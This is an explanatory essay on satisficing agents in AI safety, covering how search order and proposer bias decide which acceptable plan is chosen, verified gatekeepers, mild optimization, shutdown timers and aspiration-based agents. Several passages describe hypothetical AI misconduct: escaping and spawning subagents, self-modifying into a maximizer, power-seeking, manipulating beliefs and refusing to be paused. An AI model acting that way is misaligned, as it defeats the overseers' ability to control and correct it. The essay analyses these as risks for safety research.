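# Accepting the first good-enough plan: how search order, stopping rules and thresholds decide the outcome

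## How a search that stops at the first acceptable plan works

Satisficing means looking through options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough, while maximizing means looking for the best option. The difference matters most when there are too many options to compare side by side, as when a buyer looks at houses, a chess player searches for a move, or a computer program builds a delivery schedule. AI safety researchers are interested in satisficing because a machine that stops at "good enough" seems less likely to go to extremes than one that keeps pushing for a higher score. But usually many plans are good enough, and the search returns only one of them. Which one it returns depends on things that "good enough" doesn't specify, such as the order in which the search considers the plans.

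The procedure itself is short:

1. Propose a plan.
2. Give it a score.
3. If the score meets the threshold, accept the plan and stop.
4. If it does not, go back to step 1, or give up.

A satisficer is a procedure or agent that accepts the first plan it finds whose score meets a threshold, while a maximizer looks for the plan with the highest score. Psychologists and economists call the threshold the aspiration level. The acceptable set contains every plan that meets the threshold, including any the search never reaches. The proposer produces the candidate plans, and the search order is the sequence in which they are examined, which may be fixed in advance, learned or random. If the order is random, the proposer has a proposal distribution, which gives the probability that each plan comes up next. The stopping rule determines when the search ends, with or without an accepted plan.

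The test and the proposer are separate, so an engineer can change one without changing the other. Replacing the proposer doesn't change which plans are acceptable, but it may change which acceptable plan the search returns.

### Simon's rule

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon argued against the assumption, common in the economics of his day, that a chooser knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, and can rank all the results on one scale. He saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a model that a real organism could carry out with limited information and limited ability to calculate.

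He began by simplifying the score. Each outcome gets one of two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling his house who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price. One can object that $16,000 and $25,000 both clear the line, and that any sensible seller would rather have the $25,000. Simon's answer was that the seller may never have the two offers in front of him together. Offers come in one after another, and he may have to take or refuse each before he hears the next. (He had a fallback too: if extra money matters less and less beyond some point, a two-valued score may be a fair approximation to a finer one.)

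Stopping at the first acceptable plan can greatly reduce the effort of a search, because the searcher doesn't have to rank all the options. Simon tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves ahead, eight by each player, there are about 10^24 legal continuations. He looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, and dropped a move as soon as he found a good reply to it. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position.

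A plan often has to satisfy several criteria. Someone comparing two jobs, for example, cares about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is, but may not know how much of one to trade for another. Simon let the chooser set a minimum level for each criterion and accept any option that meets them all, so an excellent result on one criterion cannot make up for a failure on another. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, notes that he came to regard this version as the more realistic one.

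Simon described two things that can happen when no plan is acceptable. The aspiration level can fall, so that more plans become acceptable, or the chooser can widen the search to alternatives not yet considered. In Simon's terms, a more persistent organism relies more on widening the search and less on lowering its standards.

Simon coined the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in a 1956 companion paper. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he named search and satisficing as the theory's two central concepts and stressed that a chooser who follows the rule needs only a reasonable amount of calculation and very incomplete information. The chooser has to know what he would settle for, but not what other options exist.

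Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argued that satisficers and optimizers differ in their stopping rules. For example, two people in a cafeteria line may both want a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. The satisficer takes the first one that will do, while the optimizer keeps looking until the counter or the time runs out and then takes the best. They may choose the same meal, but for different reasons. A person can also combine the rules by resolving to stop at the first satisfactory meal, at the end of the counter or when time is up, whichever comes first. Schmidtz also distinguished satisficing from moderation. Someone whose idea of a satisfactory life is to be a millionaire by thirty can still be a satisficer, with a very high threshold.

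A footnote in the same paper describes a real case. Before looking for a house, the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted and decided to buy the first house that had at least 85% of them. The first one he looked at scored 85%, so he bought it, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote. By his own standard, the rule worked perfectly. But if he had seen the houses in a different order, he might well have spent those years in another house that scored 85% or more, and his rule would not have favoured one over the other.

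Simon noticed this gap but did not fill it. A chess player who finds a move that forces mate usually plays it without looking for another. Predicting which mating move he will play requires knowing which one he will look at first, and Simon wrote that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined." The house sale avoids this problem because the buyers arrive in a definite sequence, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a precise meaning.

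### Which acceptable plan comes out

With a model of the proposer, the missing prediction becomes a short calculation. In the simplest case, the proposer offers plans in a fixed order. The search returns the first plan that passes, and it returns the same plan on every run, so acceptable plans later in the order have no effect on the result.

Now suppose the proposer draws plans at random, each draw independent of the ones before. Write p(x) for the chance that plan x comes up on any one draw, A for the acceptable set, and p(A) for the total chance of all the plans in A, which is the chance that a single draw passes. For the search to end with plan x on draw number n, the first n − 1 draws must all fail, which has probability (1 − p(A))^(n−1), and then x must come up, which has probability p(x). Adding these products over every n gives a geometric series, and the sum is

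P(the search returns x) = p(x) / p(A) for every x in A,

and zero for every plan outside A. In words, the accepted plan follows the proposal distribution restricted to the acceptable set. The expected number of draws is 1 / p(A).

If the proposer is three times as likely to offer plan x as plan y, and both pass, then the search is three times as likely to return x. The threshold determines which plans can be returned but does not affect the odds between two plans that both pass. The margin by which a plan passes does not matter either, so a plan that barely passes is as likely to be returned as one that passes easily if the proposer offers them equally often.

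If the search is limited to N draws, it finds no acceptable plan with probability (1 − p(A))^N, but when it does return a plan, the formula above still gives the odds. The odds among acceptable plans also stay the same if the proposer removes each rejected plan and draws from the rest in proportion to their original weights, though the search then takes fewer draws on average.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible plans meet the threshold, and five of those 50 are harmful in some way that the score does not measure. A search in a fixed order returns whichever of the 50 comes first, which may be one of the harmful five. If the proposer instead draws plans at random, with each plan equally likely on every draw, the search takes 20 draws on average, and the accepted plan has a 10% chance of being harmful.

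If the proposer becomes ten times as likely to offer each harmful plan as any other plan, the five harmful plans have a combined weight of 50 and the 45 harmless acceptable plans have a combined weight of 45. The search then returns a harmful plan with probability 50/95, or about 53%, even though the test and the set of acceptable plans have not changed.

| Proposer | Chance that one draw passes | Average number of draws | Chance that the accepted plan is harmful |
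|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans equally likely | 5.0% | 20 | 10% |
| All 50 acceptable plans ten times as likely | 34.5% | 2.9 | 10% |
| The 5 harmful plans ten times as likely | 9.1% | 11 | 53% |
| The 5 harmful plans a hundred times as likely | 36.5% | 2.7 | 92% |
| The 5 harmful plans a tenth as likely | 4.6% | 22 | 1.1% |

A proposer that becomes better at finding all acceptable plans equally, as in the second row, speeds the search up sevenfold but leaves the share of harmful results at 10%. That share changes only when the proposer becomes more likely to offer some acceptable plans relative to others. The proposers in the second and fourth rows both need a little under three draws on average, and about a third of the plans each offers pass the test, so they are hard to tell apart by speed and pass rate alone. Yet the second row's proposer returns a harmful plan 10% of the time,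 and the fourth row's does so 90% of the time. When a search order favours some acceptable plans over others for a quality that the score does not measure, the effect is hidden optimization.

This can happen even if the proposer doesn't aim at harm, as long as the harmful plans share some feature that makes them easy to come up with. Conversely, a proposer with a mild aversion to the harmful plans makes the same test much safer, as the last row shows. Shuffling the 1,000 plans so that every order is equally likely gives the 10% in the first row.

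These numbers are illustrative. In practice nobody knows how many acceptable plans are harmful in an unmeasured way, or how strongly a given proposer favors them. The formula shows that one would need to know the proposer's relative weighting of the plans that pass.

### A proof checker as the test

In one branch of AI safety research, the test is a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof certificate that others can audit. It can prove that the system always meets the specification,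 or put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. In harder cases, it can estimate such a bound, and the estimate becomes more accurate as the verifier uses more computation.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. People care about outcomes, such as whether anybody gets hurt, and reasoning about those requires a model of what the outputs lead to.

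In the terms above, the verifier does the scoring, and the threshold is the level of risk that the specification tolerates. Dalrymple and his co-authors think that society should ideally set that level by collective deliberation. The acceptable set contains every system or plan that would earn a certificate. If the specification for an electricity grid limits the chance of a blackout in any year, a great many ways of running the grid might satisfy it. Some of them might concentrate wear on one region's equipment or charge one group of customers higher bills. If the specification does not mention wear or bills, these plans correspond to the harmful five among the fifty.

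The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all the future effects relevant to the safety specification, but the model can omit any others. A plan can therefore pass the verifier and still cause harm that the specification leaves out. A fuller specification would let fewer harmful plans pass, and because a single adequate one is so hard to write, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several at once or a learned distribution over them. The proposer would still determine how often one of the remaining harmful plans is the first acceptable plan found, even if the verifier never made a mistake.

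The procedure is most visible in Safeguarded AI, a research programme built on these ideas and run by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024), the programme's director, set out its thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. The aim is to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an autonomous AI agent operate only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help human experts write the world model and the specifications for safety and task success. Other models would search for proofs that a given AI system keeps within certain probabilistic bounds, and a formally verified proof checker would check the certificates. A training loop would meanwhile turn a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify. Dalrymple's first intended applications include electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

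The proof checker is meant for AI systems as well as people. AI systems are meant to connect to it, check whether their outputs are verifiable, "and iterate until they are." This is the four-step procedure of proposing, checking, and accepting or trying again, with a proof as the threshold.

Such a workflow searches both for a proof and for the thing to be proved safe, such as a controller for the grid or a plan of action. Order matters little in the search for a proof. Any valid proof of a bound establishes the bound, so a system may as well take the first one it finds. Order matters more in the search for a controller or plan. Two controllers with equally good certificates can differ in everything the specification leaves out, and a certificate contains no information about why one controller reached the checker before the others.

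In that second search, the programme calls for controllers that both pass the safety check and outperform uncertified ones, so training pushes towards better performance among the systems that can pass. To the extent that the specifications of task success capture what the operators want, this is a reason to expect good controllers to arrive early. The same pressure would also favour a controller that performs well through an effect nobody specified.

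The formula p(x)/p(A) for the probability of ending with plan x assumes that each attempt is an independent draw. This assumption fails when a model iterates by revising a rejected plan, because each attempt then depends on the previous one and the checker's complaint, and the probability of each plan changes between attempts. The probability of ending with x is still the sum, over every n, of the probability that the first n − 1 attempts fail and the nth is x, but this sum no longer reduces to p(x)/p(A). If each revision changes only as much as it must to satisfy the checker, the accepted plan will tend to be close to the first draft, and anything in that draft that the specification does not mention is likely to remain.

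## The case that stopping early limits optimization

Nobody can write down everything they care about, so any objective given to an AI system will be at least slightly wrong. One view is that most of the harm comes from pushing a flawed objective to its extremes, and that a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal casually gets slightly wrong results. If so, it is not very important which acceptable plan a search returns, because most plans that clear a modest threshold are ordinary and the search stops before it gets to the strange ones.

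Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this argument mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about many attributes of the world but gives the agent an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent improves the included attributes by taking resources from the others. Under a certain condition, maximizing the incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off.

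A made-up example shows how most of the harm from optimizing an incomplete goal can come at the end. Suppose a hospital has 100 units of effort to split between speed and care, and the real value of a split is the square root of one plus the square root of the other. An even split is best and gives 14.1. Someone then tells an AI system to increase speed and forgets to mention care. Going from 50 units of speed to 75 reduces the value by about 3% of that best value, and going from 75 to 100 reduces it by another 26%. A system that stops as soon as speed reaches 60 loses about half a percent.

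The numbers depend on the square roots. *Against proxy*, a philosophy paper about the same model, criticizes the general condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose and argues that two others better capture how proxies fail.

Some experiments also support stopping early. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this in simulated environments, where the true reward may rise and then fall as an agent optimizes a proxy reward. The paper's stopping rule halts optimization while more proxy reward still guarantees more true reward, given a bound on how far the two rewards can differ. The rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It also requires knowing how wrong the objective could be, which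 people usually don't know.

Optimizing hard isn't always harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies language models trained on a reward learned from human judgements, with a penalty for straying from the original model. If the errors in the learned reward are light-tailed (very large errors are extremely rare), loosening the penalty gives better and better results. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed, which is some evidence against the view that the harm lies in the extremes. But heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, and later reward models may have them.

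*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training never produces a model that satisfies its objective exactly, and that the objective never exactly matches what people intended. The paper also assumes that agents with many different goals will find power and resources useful, so strong optimization can turn these errors into a loss of human control over the system. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, which several designs try to supply.

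### Painting one car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, calls the property he wants mild optimization. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains it using the example of painting a car. A mild optimizer asked to paint one car pink does so and stops. It does not fill the galaxies with pink cars or try to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

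Mild optimization is different from low impact. A low-impact system tries to paint a car while changing as little else as possible, but it may try as hard as it can to reduce those side effects to zero. If the measure of impact has even a subtle flaw, a system optimizing that hard is likely to find it. A mild optimizer would get the impact fairly low and stop there.

Mild optimization isn't enough by itself, because a system that isn't trying very hard could still find an easy plan that fills galaxies with pink cars. Yudkowsky therefore wants to combine mild optimization with low impact and a small, clearly achievable goal, so that a flaw in one part is less likely to be fatal.

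### Capped utility, thresholds and exact targets

People often treat a capped utility function, a threshold on expected utility and an exact target as the same idea. They behave very differently.

A capped utility function gives 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. There is nothing to gain from a second pink car, so one might expect an agent with this utility function to relax after the first. But the agent is never quite certain that the car is pink. Expected utility here is just the probability of success, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance. The agent can check the paint again, guard the car, or paint a few million spare cars in case something happens to this one. Each step adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. Arbital gives the general version: if the agent can always do a little better by spending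 one more unit of energy, it will use up all the energy in the universe. The cap limits how much a success is worth and puts no limit on effort. (Making effort costly within the objective would change this.)

With a threshold on expected utility, by contrast, the agent may carry out any plan that scores at least 0.95. This is the satisficer from the previous section, with expected utility as the score. It can stop at the first plan with a 0.96 chance of a pink car, but it can also choose a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, which is above the threshold too. The rule allows mild optimization but doesn't require it, and it also allows the agent to carry out a plan to turn itself into a maximizer.

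An agent with an exact target tries to make its expected score equal a set value, so overshooting counts as a failure. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on experiments discussed below, calls such an agent "aspiring". In an apple orchard, it would aim to harvest the target number of apples on average.

| Design | Rule | Plan with a 0.96 chance | Plan with a 0.9999 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped utility | Take the plan with the highest expected utility | Loses to any surer plan | Loses to any surer plan |
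| Threshold of 0.95 | Take any plan that scores at least 0.95 | Passes | Passes |
| Exact target of 0.95 | Make the expected score equal 0.95 | Overshoots | Overshoots |

The exact target does not rule out the extreme plan, because it constrains only the agent's expected score. The agent could carry out the 0.9999 plan with probability just over 0.95 and otherwise do nothing, for an expected score of exactly 0.95.

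### Tasks with an end built in

Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, has proposed a recipe for tasks that an AI system can finish, such as preventing a catastrophe or supplying clean water. He wants to contain the underlying system rather than weaken it, and to give it a score whose maximum it can reach with a tractable amount of search.

The measure of performance should have a floor and a ceiling, or record only whether a catastrophe happened. It should also cover the whole trajectory, including the system's own actions, because a score for the final state alone ignores how the system got there. Two plans might both end with clean water for a city, even though one of them cuts off the next town's water for a year.

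Dalrymple then deals with the pink-car problem. He argues that even with a yes-or-no measure, an agent in an uncertain world can always raise its chance of success by gaining power. So he caps the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%. Unlike the cap on utility, this cap gives plans with a 99% and a 99.99% chance of success the same score, so the agent gains nothing by moving from one to the other.

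But many plans can reach 98%, and Dalrymple concedes that "the easiest plan to find" may involve an unacceptable amount of power-seeking and control over things unrelated to the task. He therefore adds a penalty for departing from the status quo, which he defines as the course the world would take if no powerful AI system acted. The cap removes the reason to prefer extreme plans, but without the penalty the search could still land on one.

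Dalrymple also points out that a system penalized for departures from a forecast has a reason to control people so that they behave as forecast. He proposes using a world model that doesn't assign precise probabilities to human decisions, and judging plans by their worst case. The system then has no single forecast to enforce, and he expects that leaving people alone will be the best way to limit the largest possible departure.

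One critic of the proposal doubted that this could work, because any useful plan has butterfly effects on the future, and the penalty would have to allow a great many side effects while still forbidding propaganda. Another suggested scoring each plan as if the irrelevant variables had kept their status quo values, so that the system would have no reason to change them or to hold them still. Dalrymple once put the chance that his overall plan would work in time at about 30%. Yudkowsky's warning about flawed impact measures also applies if the system minimizes the penalty.

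The last piece is a shutdown timer, which turns the system off at a set time whatever happens. Dalrymple prefers this to a shutdown button. An agent that will be off tomorrow can still fetch the coffee today, but it gains little from power that takes years to become useful. The timer also lets people change course regularly, provided the system hasn't harmed them too badly in the meantime.

### Handing a target down through a plan

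The most developed work on targets comes from SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The team rejects satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective function on which more is better, so Goodhart's law still applies. They prefer to give the agent a range that some quantity should fall into, which they call an aspiration. For example, a climate system might be told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. This removes the pressure towards extreme temperatures, but as with a formal specification, anything missing from the instruction can still suffer.

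The hard part is turning a target for the whole task into a choice of action now. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* starts with an agent whose world model lists the possible states, the actions available in each one and the probability of each result. The agent's target is an expected total, such as 2.5 apples by the end of the day. An easy but bad way to meet this target is to work out the highest and lowest totals the agent could expect to achieve, then flip a weighted coin between maximizing and minimizing. The average comes out right, but an agent with the task of restoring the pre-industrial climate might do it by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

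The actual algorithm looks for something more moderate:

1. For every state and action, compute the lowest and highest total the agent could expect from there. This is the feasibility interval.
2. Give each available action a target of its own. If the current target lies inside the action's interval, use it, and otherwise use the nearest end of the interval.
3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
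4. Choose between them at random, with odds that make the average equal the current target.
5. Carry out the action, see which state results, and put the new target at the same relative position in the new state's interval.

Suppose an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take the bus or stay at home. Walking always gets it there before closing time, and the bus does so two times out of three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The expected number of apples is therefore between 3 and 6 if it walks, between 2 and 4 if it takes the bus, and exactly 0 if it stays at home.

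If the agent picks walking and staying at home as its two candidates, their targets are 3 and 0. It walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it picks the bus and staying at home, the bus alone can meet the target of 2.5, so it always takes the bus. That target is a quarter of the way along the bus's interval, so if the agent reaches the market, it sets a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. Because the bus reaches the market two thirds of the time, the average is again 2.5.

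If the world model is correct and the initial target is feasible, the agent hits the target in expectation, whichever actions it picks in step 3. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, using the fact that the rescaling in the last step preserves the average.

But the two choices in the example have quite different results. With walking, the household ends up with no apples one time in six and never has more than three. With the bus, it gets none one time in three and six apples one time in six. The variance is 1.25 for walking and 4.25 for the bus. The guarantee gives no reason to prefer either, so the choice has to depend on something else.

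### What chooses among the policies that hit the target

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extended the method to several quantities at once, such as apples, oranges and money. The goal is a set of acceptable combinations, for example ten pieces of fruit in total for at most one euro each. The agent can use the remaining freedom for safety. The designer can use any method to pick one candidate action from the full list of actions. The algorithm gives that action as much probability as possible and uses the other candidates to bring the average back into the acceptable set.

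One proposed way to choose candidates is a "softmin" rule. Each action gets a penalty that combines several safety criteria, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(−β × penalty). If β is zero, every action is equally likely. If β is large, the agent almost always picks the action with the lowest penalty. One criterion measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its next state if it tried to, or if it broke down. Another measures how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people do in similar tasks. The softmin rule serves as the proposer described earlier, with preferences that the designer sets on purpose.

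They keep β moderate because minimizing the safety penalty would be another kind of optimization, with its own unintended results, which is also why Yudkowsky worries about impact measures. They also regard randomness itself as a safety measure, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

Good criteria are hard to write. Heitzig's team considered an agent that needs fourteen apples within a week and can pick at most six a day. They tried two simple penalties meant to discourage extreme actions. One made the agent pick the maximum on each of the first two days, and the other made it do nothing for four days and then rush to finish, picking the maximum on the last two. Both penalties are calculated only one step ahead, and the team now prefers criteria that account for later actions, which take more computation.

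An agent starts as a satisficer if its acceptable range runs from some minimum up to the highest achievable total. As the agent passes the range down from step to step, the algorithm may shrink it and cut off the top. Dima and colleagues note that the agent therefore avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

The planning method looks computationally practical, at least in theory. The computation per task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the world model. Before planning starts, the agent needs a few reference policies whose expected totals surround the target. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find them. In experiments with random decision trees, the number of search rounds seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities, and a simple random model predicts 2d + 1 rounds for d quantities, or seven for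 three.

### Tests, and a change of direction

All of this assumes the agent already has a good model of the world. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes a two-month internship project, supervised by Heitzig, on agents that have to learn instead. In Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error to estimate each action's long-run reward.

The simplest version has the agent go a fixed fraction λ of the way from the worst action to the best at every step, where λ is 0 for a minimizer and 1 for a maximizer. This turned out to be a poor way to control the result. In one small example the average return was 20λ², so an agent set halfway gets a quarter of the maximum. The relationship also looked quadratic in a simulated boat race.

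The version that hands down a target did better in a repeated gambling game, where the agent chooses among several slot machines. Its average return eventually came close to the target, but it got there by collecting too much reward early in each episode and then avoiding reward towards the end. The results were worse in the more complex test environments. To maximize reward, an agent only has to identify the best action, but to hit a target it needs the actual values, and learned values are often wrong. After 100,000 training steps, the estimates in the boat race and the gambling game were still too low. After a million, the rescaling method did as well as a cruder one that subtracts each reward from the remaining target. On an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit, the best version still performed poorly.

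These are small experiments by someone who describes the work as a first project in reinforcement learning, and they don't show that the approach fails at scale. But they suggest that aiming for a set amount is harder to learn than getting as much as possible.

The more recent papers have moved away from fixed targets. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the agent a measure to increase, which is how much power people have to reach whatever goals they might have. The measure is logarithmic, so someone who can reliably choose among eight goals has three bits of power. The total across people gives more weight to those with less power. The agent maximizes this total "softly", with a parameter β that sets how strongly it favours better actions. If one action is certain to lead to a state that scores one unit higher than another's, the agent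 is 2^β times as likely to take it, which is twice as likely for β = 1 and about a thousand times as likely for β = 10. The paper is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham plan a companion paper with empirical tests.

This agent has no point at which it has done enough, so its mildness depends entirely on β and on how good the measure of power is. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, included a learning experiment in a gridworld and concluded that such systems might be safer than ones that maximize an external reward. It also lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused or destroyed. The paper leaves open whether these are bad, since they happen only when they increase the measure of human power. An agent that refuses to be paused is very different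 from one that paints a single car and stops, and a lower β would only make the refusal less likely.

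## The case that the search order decides the outcome

In every design in the previous section, several plans meet the threshold or several policies hit the target, and something has to pick one of them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2015 that the definition of a satisficer gives no reason to expect the pick to be an ordinary plan, though people who trust early stopping do expect this.

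### One paperclip, many plans

In Armstrong's example, an agent's utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it makes. Its threshold is an expected utility of 0.5, and within the next minute it can press a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop. It could also write a giant Harry Potter fan fiction and get people on Reddit to think of creative ways to press the button. Or it could escape, send a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. All these plans produce the paperclip, so they all meet the threshold.

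The agent could even turn itself into a maximizer of almost any other quantity. If pressing the button increases that quantity, the new maximizer will press it, and if pressing the button decreases it, a maximizer of its negative will. So on a task this easy, about half of all possible maximizers would pass the test.

Armstrong concluded that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The definition doesn't limit the agent to the minimum required, as people assume, so designers have to add any mildness on purpose. One reader asked why the agent would bother with cream cheese if it gained nothing by it, but a satisficer can accept a plan without gaining anything from it. The threshold gives it no reason to choose or avoid the cream cheese.

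Another reader began with the chess champion Emanuel Lasker's maxim that a player who sees a good move should look for a better one. A maximizer stops when it can prove that it has the best move, so its choice can be predicted from the position. A satisficer takes the first good move it sees, so its choice depends on how its algorithm works. Simon ran into the same problem sixty years earlier with the chess player who finds a mating move.

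"Undefined" is a slight exaggeration, because any actual program will do something definite.

### A satisficer can maximize something else

Let v be any quantity that assigns each plan a number, such as its cost, its length or how much control it gives the agent over other people. Suppose the proposer offers a finite list of plans in descending order of v, and at least one of them meets the threshold. Call the set of acceptable plans A and the accepted plan x.

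1. Every plan before x failed the test, or the search would have stopped there.
2. So every other plan in A comes after x.
3. The order is descending, so no plan after x has a higher v than x.
4. Therefore x has the highest v of all the plans in A.

The agent has followed the satisficing rule exactly, and it has returned the plan that a maximizer of v would choose from A. Inspecting the test wouldn't reveal v. If v is control over other people, the agent returns the most controlling plan that passes the test. If v is the score itself, the agent looks at the best plan first and behaves just like the maximizer it was meant to replace, however low the threshold is.

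Any fixed search order is the descending order of some quantity v, because the plan in position k can be given the value −k. Every satisficer with a fixed order therefore maximizes something, so the claim that it does is nearly empty unless v can be described without referring to the search. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed that attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile if the goal and the system's power together give a shorter description of what happens. "It returns the cheapest plan that passes" meets this criterion, but "it returns whichever passing plan it looks at first" doesn't.

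The search order doesn't have to be strict. The proposer might instead offer plans at random, each with probability proportional to 2^(βv), where β sets how strongly it favours high values of v. By the formula p(x)/p(A), the acceptable plans keep the same relative weights when one is accepted. If β is zero, they are all equally likely. As β grows, the accepted plan is increasingly likely to be the one in A with the highest v. The softmin rule in the previous section has the same form, with a v that the designers chose for safety.

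### Measuring the hidden optimization

Yudkowsky's post also gives a way to measure how much selection has taken place. It uses the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, ranked by preference. The power of the optimization, in bits, is log2 of one over this share. If one in eight possible outcomes is at least as good, the power is three bits.

We can measure hidden optimization by applying the same formula within the acceptable set, ranking the plans by v. If the accepted plan has the highest v of 50 acceptable plans, the search order contributes log2 50, or about 5.6 bits. If it has the fifth highest, the order contributes about 3.3 bits, and if it ranks in the middle, the order contributes one bit.

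The threshold does some selecting too, and the two amounts add up. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and the search returns the one with the highest v among those that pass:

| Plans that pass | Bits from the threshold | Bits from the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

In the earlier example, where 50 of 1,000 plans pass, the test narrows the choice by a factor of 20, and a strict search order then narrows it by a factor of 50, to a single plan. With an easier test, more plans would pass, so the order would narrow the choice even more.

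A single run is weak evidence, because a random order also returns the plan with the highest v one time in 50. Over many runs, a random order scores about 1.4 bits on average. Choosing v after seeing the result can also inflate the score, since almost any plan is the best by some measure. Yudkowsky advises inferring a mind's unknown preferences from some of the evidence and then using them to predict the rest. For a search, that means guessing v from some tasks and checking it on others.

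Because the measure uses only the ranking, it ignores how much better one plan is than another. In the example of the five harmful plans among 50, returning a harmful plan scores at most 3.3 bits, whether the harm is a scratched bumper or a death. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that coming second out of three should count for more if second place is nearly as good as first. The post tries to account for the size of the differences, but its attempt depends too heavily on the worst possible outcome, and it leaves the problem open.

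The other weakness is the baseline. If 41 of the 50 plans are trivial variants of one another, there are only ten different plans, and choosing the best of them is worth 3.3 bits instead of 5.6. A commenter on the 2023 post thought that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. For hidden optimization, the natural default is the distribution of plans a trusted proposer would have returned, and counting every plan equally is only a stand-in for that.

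### Where an order comes from

Most searches are too slow if they check plans in an arbitrary order, so programmers use methods that reach acceptable plans early. Nobody would deliberately sort plans by how much harm they do, but each of these methods tends to reach some kinds of plan before others.

Breadth-first search examines all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on, so the first acceptable plan it finds is always one of the shortest. Best-first search keeps a list of partial plans and always extends the one that looks most promising according to a heuristic, or rule of thumb. For a delivery route, the heuristic might be the estimated time remaining. The search then tends to return fast routes even if the customer only asked for delivery by Friday, and it may send lorries past a school to save two minutes.

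In these cases a person wrote the heuristic and could, in principle, work out which plans it favours. That is harder with a learned heuristic. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which draft schedules will pass its checks, using schedules that passed before. If many of those relied on a few drivers who never refuse overtime, the model will rank similar schedules highly. In effect, v now measures how closely a draft resembles the schedules that passed before, although nobody wrote that criterion down.

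A trained proposer can sharpen a preference even when the training signal doesn't contain it. In the simplest model, the proposer has one adjustable weight for each plan and draws plans with probability proportional to e^weight. The basic policy-gradient rule, a standard method in reinforcement learning, changes the weight of plan x in proportion to

p(x) × (reward of x − average reward).

Suppose a plan earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Plan x comes up 30% of the time and plan y 10%, both pass, and everything else fails, so the average reward is 0.4. One training step of size 1 adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the weight of x and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the weight of y. The odds of x over y rise from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, and they keep rising with further training. Both plans earned the same reward, but x gained more because the proposer already tried it more often.

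This depends on the update rule. A variant called the natural policy gradient would raise both weights equally and leave the odds unchanged. Real models also share their weights among many plans, so the preference can change in ways that this model doesn't capture.

Dalrymple's remark in the previous section about the easiest plan to find concerns an order of this kind, where v is ease of discovery.

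### Becoming a maximizer as an acceptable plan

A satisficer can meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this plan is likely to be attractive. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so unless others punish the agent for being one, becoming a maximizer yields at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer. If the agent can edit its own code, this may also be less work than carrying out a complicated strategy itself, since it can leave the strategy to its successor. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers manage to ban every version of this plan.

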